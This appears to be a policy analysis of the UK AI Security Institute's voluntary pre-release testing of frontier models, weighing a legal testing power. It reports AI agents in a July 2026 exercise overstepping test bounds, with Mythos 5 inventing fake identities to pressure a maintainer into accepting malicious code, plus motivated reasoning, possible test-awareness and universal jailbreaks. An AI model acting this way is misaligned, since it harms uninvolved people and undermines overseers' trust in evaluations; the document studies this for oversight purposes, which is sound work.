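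The case for a guaranteed testing period is strongest for open models, whose weights are public. Without that guarantee, AISI needs permission to examine such a model before release, and afterwards it is too late to prevent the release. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Metreweli said in Doha, "Released models cannot be recalled". This is literally true of open models, because anyone may have kept a copy. If a problem is found in a closed model after release, the developer can still repair the model or take it offline, although people may misuse it in the meantime.

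### Companies that decline avoid scrutiny

Voluntary testing exposes the companies that agree to it to bad publicity. The Star reported in May 2026 that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and named Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A developer that refused testing would have avoided that publicity, and some customers might take the absence of bad news as a sign of safety. Companies that expect bad results have the most reason to refuse, so a voluntary system is likely to miss some of the models that most need testing.

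The government could put pressure on developers without a legal power to compel them. UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reports that in 2024 the House of Commons science committee urged the next government to name any company that did not submit its models. Reports at the time suggested that several developers had not given AISI the early access it wanted. Naming companies that refuse would reduce the advantage of refusing. But ministers will not say which models AISI is testing, so they would have to give up that confidentiality first. Naming companies would also work best on those that want a reputation for safety, and those companies are probably already cooperating.

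A legal duty could cover every company that sells to British customers. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought Britain could impose such a duty on its own, as a condition of entering a market of nearly 70 million people, though it also wanted to align the rules with those of the United States and the European Union. MPs on the business committee were more cautious, because most of the strongest models come from firms outside British jurisdiction.

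### Testers may soften what they publish

A body that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason not to embarrass the company over its current one, even if nobody makes a threat. An official drafting a report might soften the wording, or move an awkward result to a private letter, sincerely believing that keeping access does more for the public than one blunt paragraph. Sometimes the official would be right, which makes it difficult to condemn the habit and even more difficult to detect it.

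There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding to please a developer. The closest is Ritchie's remark that AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos model "emphasised increased capabilities as much as risks". This is very weak evidence, because Mythos was notable for its ability to hack, and in an evaluation of hacking, greater capability means greater risk.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews with dozens of specialists provide some indirect evidence. Many of the evaluators interviewed said that current practices suited companies better than regulators or the public, though they were talking about the choice of tests. Companies tend to measure performance and failures that would damage their reputation, and may neglect failures that would matter more to society. An institute could inherit that bias even if it published every result in full.

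AISI has disclosed that every leading model had major safety gaps, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that it avoids offending developers. Still, outsiders cannot compare what the institute publishes with what it leaves out. It also works closely with developers. Davies, a computer scientist at AISI, told The Star that companies try to fix the problems it finds and report back: "They actually strengthen their system with us." A good partnership should work this way, but such closeness also makes it natural for the institute to be tactful.

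A legal right to test models would remove the institute's fear of losing access, but it might give the institute a new reason for caution. If findings could lead to penalties, companies would challenge them, and the institute's own lawyers might start to prefer milder wording.

### Getting a model and stopping its release

The government could have the power to obtain a model, which would give it information, without having the power to stop the model's release. Many supporters of legislation want both powers, and the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that testing is meaningful only if a regulator can refuse approval. The business committee lists the two as separate gaps, which is clearer.

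The five objections to relying on goodwill mostly support the first power. If companies can withdraw, narrow or refuse access, a legal right to test the model is the obvious remedy, and testers would no longer have to worry about being invited back. Late findings give some support to the second power, blocking a release, since a company may ignore a warning that arrives the day before launch. But a guaranteed testing period would solve much of that problem without letting anyone block the product.

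The best argument for a power to stop releases comes from cases where testers had access and it made no difference to the decision. Ritchie gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release. The company set up Project Glasswing to choose which businesses should get the model early so they could prepare their defences. AISI was able to examine Mythos, but the British government had no formal say in who received it, and more access would not have given it one.

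Anneliese Dodds made a similar complaint about Grok, but her example is less clear than Ritchie's because she did not say whether AISI had tested the version that made the sexualised images. A right to test might have helped if AISI had not tested that version, but if it had, only a power to act on the results would have helped. According to Westminster Brief, Dodds also pointed out that even Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, was calling for mandatory vetting.

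Mistakes do more harm under the second power, because an unnecessary ban keeps a useful product from everyone, while an unnecessary test takes up staff time and puts some company secrets at risk. To use the power fairly, a regulator would need to know how much danger is too much, but the business committee found that Britain has no agreed definition of acceptable harm. The regulator would also need reliable tests, and the Ada Lovelace Institute itself argues that tests of a model reveal little about the safety of the products people build with it. This makes them a weak basis for banning models, although the institute hopes that approval powers would push companies and regulators to develop better ones.

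A government could control releases without obtaining any models. Drug regulators rely heavily on trials that manufacturers run to official standards, and refuse approval when the evidence is poor. An AI regulator could likewise put the burden of proof on developers, but it would then depend on the companies' own tests, which is the problem the government founded AISI to solve.

### Who should hold the power

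ControlAI would give the powers to AISI, where the technical experts already work. Ritchie would keep AISI separate from a new regulator and strictly limit what the two share, so that companies stay candid with testers. He says that financial services solved a similar problem decades ago, and that developers already trust AISI not to pass confidential information to Ofcom or the competition regulator. The business committee leans towards Ritchie's view. It describes AISI as "not a regulator" and asks ministers to protect the voluntary cooperation behind its work.

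The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated in 2024 that established safety regulators typically need more than £100 million a year, and suggested that fees or levies on the industry might pay for a separate regulator. According to Business Quarter, Metreweli put AISI's own funding at £80 million a year, compared with more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide.

Strictly separating AISI from the regulator would also preserve a problem that the Ada Lovelace Institute raised in 2026. According to MLex's summary, the institute complained that AISI is disconnected from regulatory action, so finding a risk does not lead to preventing it. If AISI cannot tell the regulator what it found, the regulator must repeat the tests or act without the results. One compromise would be for AISI to pass on formal test results, with protected use covering whatever engineers volunteer in conversation.

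## How deep and how candid cooperative access has been

Ministers say AISI gets access because it is good at testing, and critics reply that a company can quietly give it less access. Since 2025, AISI and the developers have published enough to partly check these claims. Their accounts describe what testers could examine, what they found, and a serious incident in July 2026 that AISI and Anthropic investigated separately.

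### From ordinary use to training records

A paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, divides access into three levels (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Black-box testers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box testers also get some inside information, such as the model's unedited reasoning. White-box testers can inspect everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents. These levels are slightly too coarse for the argument about AISI.

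Testers with ordinary access use the model as any customer would. This is the right way to find out what a criminal with a subscription could get from the product, but testers learn much less about the underlying model. If it refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, for example, they cannot tell whether it is able to. Hurel and colleagues cite Stephen Casper and others, who argue that testers with this level of access can mistake what caused an answer because they do not know how the developer built the model.

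Testing a model with its safeguards off shows whether it can do what it normally refuses to do. The developer can disable the filters around the model or supply a "helpful-only" version that answers requests the public version would refuse. Testers then see roughly the most an attacker could do after getting past every protection. This kind of access does not fit clearly into RUSI's three levels. Hurel and colleagues group changes to safety controls with changes to a model's internals, but a developer can turn off a filter for testers without letting them modify the model.

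Reading a model's reasoning helps testers understand why it acted as it did. Current models usually write out working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, but customers often see only a summary. In simulated hacking exercises that AISI reported in October 2026, neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ever delivered malicious code to an outsider, so testers who saw only whether the code was delivered would have given both models the same perfect score. The notes showed that when GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, point out that a model deterred only by obstacles could attack more often where attacking is easier.

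Access to a model's internals means being able to read its weights and its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. Activations offer a check on the model's written reasoning, which can leave things out. Anthropic used them in September 2026 when it assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises it was running. In the incident involving Mythos 5, it found weak signs that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Techniques for reading activations are still immature, so this access currently adds less than one might expect.

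The deepest access is to records of how the developer trained the model and what the model has since done inside the company. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered a break-in that one of its models had committed in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no other cases as severe. It also checked whether a habit of biased reasoning had grown during training runs, and found it had not. Testers with only the finished model cannot run either check. RUSI's list of access types includes training data but not a company's internal use of its models, where MPs on the business committee thought controls were weak.

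Deeper access is riskier for a developer to grant. Hurel and colleagues rate each type of access against security risks such as model theft, tampering and accidental leaks. Even ordinary use carries some risk, because a rival can train a copy on the model's answers. The research may give developers' worries more weight than a government would, because Google supported it, staff from frontier developers joined the workshops behind it, and it covers private evaluators, not governments. But the worries are reasonable. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model ended up on a public file-sharing network.

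Nobody has settled how much access is enough. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues report that researchers find the phrase ambiguous. An Act of Parliament with similar wording would be ambiguous too, and AISI and a developer could spend the weeks before a launch arguing about what "sufficient" meant.

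### Where AISI stands on this scale

AISI's own reports and the companies' disclosures give a fair idea of how far its access has gone.

| Type of access | Nearest RUSI level | What AISI is known to have had |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Black-box | Yes |
| Use with safeguards off | No clear equivalent | Yes, for OpenAI models in 2025 and for both OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2026 |
| The model's reasoning | Grey-box | Yes, in full, for eight OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2026 |
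| Internals | Grey-box in part, white-box in full | None reported in the 2025 or 2026 work described here |
| Training and internal-use records | Mostly white-box | AISI said in 2026 that it lacked information about training |

AISI gets much more access than a customer does. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported in 2024 that testers usually just sent prompts to a model. By 2026 AISI was reading the complete reasoning of some of the world's strongest models with their hacking filters switched off. AISI said in its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, that it could disable the filters because it was "a trusted testing partner". Access deepened over these two years without any law requiring it, which is good evidence for the ministers' side.

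The table also supports the critics' case, because AISI lacks the kind of access that would best explain why a model behaves badly. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which rewards finishing a task contributed to the behaviour they studied. They call their evidence fairly indirect because they lacked the training details and experimental data they would need to be confident.

### What the access produced in 2025

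In autumn 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The lawyer Tom Whittaker summarised both accounts for the firm Burges Salmon in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

The two government bodies attacked several versions of the filters Anthropic had built for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a range of ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. Anthropic adjusted some filters and, in response to other findings, changed the design of the system. Design changes are a better sign of useful testing, because a company can patch one successful attack without fixing the underlying weakness.

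AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can carry out tasks online. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by changing the products, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters. CAISI separately found two flaws that could let an attacker take control of someone's ChatGPT Agent session and impersonate them. OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

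AISI had helpful-only versions of the models for this work, and it could read the reasoning of the monitor that OpenAI used to catch dangerous requests. A tester with that access can see what gave a failed attack away and adjust the next attempt, while an outsider learns only that something blocked the attack. A patient criminal might eventually make the same adjustments by trial and error. According to Whittaker's summary, deep access before deployment and sustained contact with the companies helped testers find more sophisticated flaws and developers fix them faster.

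This supports the claim that cooperation can provide depth, but slightly weakens the claim that a law could not. People now know that helpful-only versions and monitor reasoning exist, so Parliament could name both in a statute, though drafters would still miss whatever developers invent next.

The accounts also come from the companies and government bodies involved, all of which had reason to make the partnership look worthwhile. They report how many vulnerabilities were found, but that number does not show how serious each one was or how many remained. Nobody ran the same tests with shallower access for comparison, though it is hard to see how testers could have done as well without seeing the monitor's reasoning.

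That December, AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing. The report covers hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and AI's influence on people. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the findings strengthen safeguards and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example of a company that delayed or cancelled a release because of them. The 2025 disclosures are good evidence that developers fix flaws AISI finds, but there is much less evidence that its findings affect when or whether they launch a product.

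### The July 2026 incident

In 122 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks to compare a new hacking exercise with an older one. Staff gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. They also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff investigated and found that an AI agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Over the following days, they reviewed all 122 runs.

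In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which invented several online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a software project to accept its code. The maintainer refused. In another case, a member of the public grew suspicious of the code and opened it only in a sealed environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

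The problem was more common with Mythos 5 than across all the models. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44.

AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going out of bounds, but agents sometimes did so even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need telling. Nobody was watching the runs live either. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

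The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and changed its test design, and was able to resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

RUSI's matrix mostly concerns people who steal, tamper with or leak a model. In July the danger came from the model itself. The access made the test both informative and dangerous, because filters that would have blocked an attack would also have hidden how readily Mythos 5 attempted one. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. Break-ins during tests that another partner had built for Anthropic gave it good reason to do so, but the change shows that a developer can attach new conditions to deep access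 whenever it likes.

### Two investigations of one model

On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of Mythos 5's behaviour. They had shared and discussed their findings while investigating. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, and that a larger group could read versions with sensitive details removed.

AISI's researchers replayed the incident in simulation and changed the information the model had. Mythos 5 kept attacking in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm a real person. When they added a section to the model's summary of its own work telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays. It often claimed that its target was simulated and gave poor reasons for this. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad reason, and every one they observed favoured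 carrying on, which they called "motivated reasoning". In September, Anthropic had reached a similar view of its own incidents, describing "biased reasoning" and recklessness.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations' investigations disagree about whether newer models do better because of better training or because they are more aware of being tested. In 100 simulated scenarios, AISI found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Better training could explain this improvement, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour. A model that suspects a test may behave well only because of it. AISI said it could not tell the two explanations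 apart.

In its September assessment, Anthropic had suggested that changes in training caused a decline in biased reasoning. It had some evidence for this, because biased reasoning fell on a separate test when the company added more training exercises aimed at good behaviour. AISI could not run that experiment, which requires access to the training process. The disagreement is therefore partly about evidence that only Anthropic can examine, and AISI left the matter open rather than take the company's word.

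However, the company had itself reported far worse figures than AISI's for the two newer models. In September it said that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in its replica of a similar case, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The tests differed, so neither set of figures is wrong, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression of how safe the newer models are. This is a practical reason to have at least two organisations test the same model.

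Anthropic also used harsher language than AISI. It called Mythos 5's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), whereas AISI had written in August of "potentially deceptive behaviours". The two did not seriously dispute who was responsible for the test conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that the model "had been deliberately given internet access", as AISI had already said.

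### Candour on each side

AISI was open about its own failure. It published within a week, named the models and explained what it had got wrong. The failure would have been hard to keep quiet, though, because the agents had approached real people and AISI had to ask GitHub, which hosted the project, to help clear up.

On 28 September 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, based on tests it ran before OpenAI released the model. Astra attacked outsiders in simulated exercises more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The attacks affected nobody outside the simulation, so AISI could have shared the result only with OpenAI. This is the strongest public evidence that AISI does not soften its findings to keep its access, though it is only one case.

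Anthropic was candid after the event. In July it said that its models had attacked real systems in its own incidents because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the model claimed to believe. A company under threat of a fine might well have kept the earlier, more comforting explanation, though Anthropic's openness does not prove this.

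Anthropic did not warn testers about Mythos 5's misbehaviour before they ran into it, apparently because it did not know. Such warnings are part of the case for partnership. In the model's system card, a document published with it to describe its tests and risks, Anthropic had called its behaviour "roughly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In AISI's later scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%, although Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory and its rate might have been higher in longer runs. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

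A law that required companies to report known dangers would not have helped either, for the same reason. Requiring them to search their own records might have done more. Evidence of the January break-in was in Anthropic's files for about seven months, and the company found it only while gathering transcripts for an outside investigator. If it had looked sooner, it could have warned AISI what its models might do with an open internet connection.

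AISI had one public warning before its problem runs. eWeek reports that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had reached the internet during a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI's runs began four days later with internet access open. AISI had little time to redesign the test but enough to postpone it.

### What AISI cannot see, and what the public cannot

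AISI's researchers relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, and Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify either. Reading the models' activations might eventually help, but for now, if a model's written reasoning leaves out the real reason for an action, AISI has little to check it against.

Even complete access, whether voluntary or required by law, would leave some problems with testing. In 89% of AISI's simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. AISI left the model out of one set of experiments because it could not trust the results, and said it was working on more realistic simulations. Tests can also become too easy. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that in December 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest hacking exercise AISI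 had built. When a model completes every exercise, testers cannot tell how far its abilities exceed what the tests require.

Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives deeper access to another tester, the independent evaluation organisation METR, to investigate the four incidents from Anthropic's own testing. For an initial eight weeks, METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to Anthropic's employees, who have permission to share confidential information with it. Voluntary cooperation can evidently extend to internal records and staff. But the need for permission complicates the idea that engineers will casually share hunches with testers, because employees normally owe their company confidentiality even when a tester has no power to punish the company.

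The public descriptions of AISI's agreements leave it unclear whether developers may review its findings before publication. Anthropic clearly knew a good deal about the October findings in advance, since the two teams had been discussing them. It would be sensible to let developers check a draft for trade secrets or instructions that criminals could use. Giving them a right to object to the conclusions would be much more worrying, because readers could not know what AISI had changed. Anthropic apparently had no veto over the October report's conclusions, or did not use one, since AISI publicly declined to credit the company's newer models with better alignment.

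Outsiders are also judging cooperation from cases the participants chose to publish, or could hardly avoid publishing. If a developer gave AISI a week of ordinary use and ignored the findings, neither would have much reason to announce it. The detailed evidence also comes from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which made all eight models in AISI's October scenarios and the products in the 2025 disclosures. Google DeepMind also gives AISI its models before release, according to Narayan, but these reports do not show whether AISI can read the reasoning of Google's models or switch off their safeguards.

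## How early access comes, how long it lasts and which models it covers

AISI's testers have had deep access to some models, but such access is of limited use if it arrives the day before a launch. Critics say that when a release is close, developers hand models over late or skip AISI altogether. Checking this requires knowing, for each model, when the developer had a version worth testing, when AISI received it and when customers did. Developers announce the customer release date but rarely publish the other two.

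### The promise made at Bletchley

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed before the Bletchley summit to give AISI their latest models ahead of release. Reports of Rishi Sunak's speech there named eight companies, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, but described a vaguer agreement to "deepen" the access the government's taskforce already had. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, wrote that "details were light". The lack of detail became a problem within months, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise with unpublished terms.

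In spring 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with AISI before releasing them. Only Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving AISI time to test it first. Anthropic's Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Yet by 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were working closely with AISI, so they evidently overcame the difficulty without a law.

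AISI's own account that year was more positive. It described "real engagement from the leading companies" but mentioned only one frontier model that AISI had tested before deployment. If Politico was right, that model was presumably Google's. AISI's larger exercise, in April 2024, used models that were already public.

On 28 May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that the Politico report, if true, "would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission". Research Professional News described access to future models as a "major concern" for the committee, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin linked this concern to AISI's lack of power to compel companies.

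Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that, besides the names of companies that had refused, the committee wanted to know which models AISI had tested before release, what the tests involved, what they found and what the developers changed as a result. It also asked whether any developer had declined to make a change, and what reason they gave. Regular answers would have settled a good part of today's argument. When Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether AISI had tested every model the companies had agreed to provide, it got no response.

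By November 2024, AISI had completed its first year and tested 16 models, one of them from OpenAI (Hersey 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). Officials said that companies had come forward because the institute was "world leading", an argument ministers still make. The total probably includes models that were already public when AISI tested them, so it is less impressive than it looks.

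Officials also said in 2024 that AISI wanted to work with more companies, and that the legislation Labour had promised would make this easier. Two years later Jonathan Reynolds warned that Britain might lose its access if it passed a law. Neither prediction came with much evidence, but the officials who expected a law to help were the ones recruiting developers at the time.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

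Google fared better than its rivals in the 2024 dispute, but it was the next company accused of breaking its word. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) asked whether AISI had evaluated the model, as it had earlier Gemini models, and Google did not say in its statement.

Google published a model card, its name for a system card, 22 days after the release. It was eight pages long and had only a brief section on safety tests. In a later update, Google said that outside testers had examined the model but did not name them.

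In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The campaign group PauseAI published the letter, whose signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne. Google told TIME that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI". TIME also confirmed that Google had not given AISI the model before releasing it. Both statements can be true if AISI tested the model only after its release, but in that case Google's reply did not answer the complaint about early access.

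The lawmakers had a strong case on publication. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google pledged to be publicly transparent about its safety evaluations, but for 22 days it published nothing about the evaluations of a model people were already using. Their case on AISI's access is weaker. The Seoul pledge let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. Companies promised the fuller version to their home government, which for Google is the United States, and they committed to outside evaluation only "as appropriate". A company could therefore sign the pledge, deny AISI access, and plausibly argue that it had kept its word.

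Gemini 2.5 Pro is still a clear example of what critics mean. Google released the model before giving AISI access, though it had not quarrelled with AISI or ended its agreement. The lapse does not seem to have lasted. By January 2026, someone asking a question in Parliament treated it as known that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3.

### Astra and the days before a launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. AISI says it tested the model before its public release, with the filters against hacking switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on launch day, included AISI's main findings, some of them unflattering.

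AISI had written a new test for the occasion, based on recent cases in which AI models attacked real open-source projects. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra targeted parties outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This suggests that clearer instructions prevent most of the attacks, which is useful for a developer to know before launch.

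When Astra launched, AISI did not yet know whether the model had attacked only because it had correctly guessed that its surroundings were simulated. The system card says AISI was still running experiments on this. AISI published its full report 25 days after the launch. More time before the launch might not have settled the question, since in October AISI still did not trust Astra's results in one set of experiments.

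In describing these tests, OpenAI does not say how many days AISI had, but it does say that Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception, had three. For two of those days, Apollo had high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. It found little misbehaviour, but Astra frequently noticed it was being evaluated. Apollo was unusually plain for a tester about needing longer. It said the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the "limited evaluation window".

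AISI may have had more time than Apollo. By launch day it had designed a new test and run it about a thousand times, and had separately checked whether Astra would sabotage safety research. AISI's own incident of this kind came to light on 28 July, so it probably spent no more than about five weeks on the new test, and it could have begun designing the test before it had the model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, writes that AISI tested Astra in the week of its release, which would mean a few days at most if taken literally, but this is a passing remark in a news story about another model.

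A short window is also less of a problem when the testers are ready for it, because most of the work can happen before the model arrives. In November AISI tested a pre-deployment version of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network took five months to design, build and secure, while the model's fastest successful attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

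Developers now release models faster than AISI can build exercises like Zero Energy. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card 75 days after the one for GPT-6, about half the time Zero Energy took. Rushed tests are also more likely to go wrong, and they leave less time for a second attempt. Zero Energy had a setup error that initially gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though nothing suggests that haste caused it.

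### The record, model by model

Burges Salmon describes "comprehensive pre-deployment access" and live signals from the companies' filters in the 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not give dates for each model. It is harder to tell whether several 2026 models were tested before or after launch. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's scores on expert hacking tasks for four of them, from 71.4% for GPT-5.5 down to 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, but the scores don't show when the tests took place.

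AISI also tested Mythos 5 while Anthropic was restricting it to selected American organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In the table, "unclear" means the source in that row does not settle the point, though the developer's system card might.

| Model | Developer | Tested by AISI before launch? | Days AISI had | Kind of access | Source |
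|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Google DeepMind | No | 0 | None before launch | TIME |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Anthropic | Probably | Unclear | Several versions of the filters | Burges Salmon |
| GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent (2025) | OpenAI | Probably | Unclear | Helpful-only versions, reasoning of the safety monitor | Burges Salmon |
| Gemini 3 (2025) | Google DeepMind | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Parliamentary question, January 2026 |
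| Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Enough for hacking tests | Digital Watch |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (2026) | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Enough for hacking tests | Digital Watch |
| Mythos 5 (2026) | Anthropic | Tested during restricted release | Unclear | Hacking filters off | eWeek |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Hacking filters off | eWeek |
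| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | Yes | Unclear | Hacking filters off, full reasoning | OpenAI |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Anthropic | No | 0 | None before launch | Jones |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | OpenAI | Yes | Unclear | Hacking safeguards off | Thesis9 |

Only the two zeros in the days column are firm numbers. Jones calls Mythos 5.1, which is part of the autumn dispute over access, the first model that Anthropic released without going through AISI, but Anthropic had already done this with Claude 3.

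These models confirm the complaint that developers sometimes skip AISI. They do not show that developers regularly squeeze its testing into the last few days before release, because nobody has published the length of any testing window AISI was given. Kanishka Narayan's claim that Britain gets its first look "well before deployment" is just as hard to check. Outside testers in general get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days, so knowing that AISI had "pre-deployment access" to a model reveals very little about how thoroughly it could test that model.

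### Who does not take part

Narayan says the agreements cover almost every frontier model from Western developers, but the government has not named the exceptions. He will not discuss models under test, so the public does not know whether the agreements cover xAI's models.

Meta's position is only slightly clearer. Politico listed it among the companies that had not shared models in 2024. In October 2026 its representatives were among those who told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee how they work with AISI. Meta therefore has some relationship with the institute, which could be anything from joint research to sharing unreleased models. Microsoft and Mistral were each on one of the Bletchley lists, and neither has a model in the table.

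A company may be missing from AISI's tests because it refused a request or because AISI never approached it, perhaps judging its models too weak to be worth the staff time. The Commons science committee asked in 2024 which companies fell into each group. Without that information, a long list of missing companies could mean that voluntary access is failing, or only that AISI is choosing its targets sensibly.

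The same uncertainty applies to the Chinese makers of open-weight models. The AI Security Institute says that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by six to ten months through most of 2025, and that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro have narrowed that gap. The institute does not say in its summary whether it asked either developer for the model before publication.

Early access would be most valuable for open models, because nobody can recall them after release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats the lack of safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate gap from the lack of a power to get models. As open models catch up with closed ones, those released untested are becoming more capable.

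A Chinese company would probably hesitate to send an unreleased model to a British security body, but AISI could easily ask, and it would learn something even from a refusal. A British testing law would also be hard to enforce against such a company. Parliament could, however, apply one to Western developers of open models that sell to British customers, and voluntary agreements could cover these developers too.

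### Why a window might be short

If AISI got only three or four days with Astra, as Apollo did, a critic would say that OpenAI deliberately let its testers in too late to hold up the launch but early enough to appear in the system card. OpenAI would gain from this timing even if nobody there planned it. Launch dates are tied to contracts and publicity, and a team under pressure will tend to shorten whichever step has no fixed length.

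Another, more innocent explanation for the short testing time is that developers keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release, and often finish its safeguards last. Testers want the version that customers will get, because results from an earlier one may not apply to it. Apollo tested what OpenAI's card calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra, and a near-final version cannot exist very long before the final one. On this view, testers who want more time have to accept an earlier version of the model.

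The system card suggests that this explanation is incomplete. OpenAI was using Astra internally before the launch, at first under restrictions and then more widely as a coding agent. OpenAI also says it realised that Astra might reach its highest level of hacking ability "soon after" the Hugging Face incident, which it disclosed on 21 July. The phrase is vague but suggests late July or August. For weeks before 3 September, then, OpenAI seems to have had a version well worth testing. AISI may have had that version too, but if it did not, unfinished training was not the reason.

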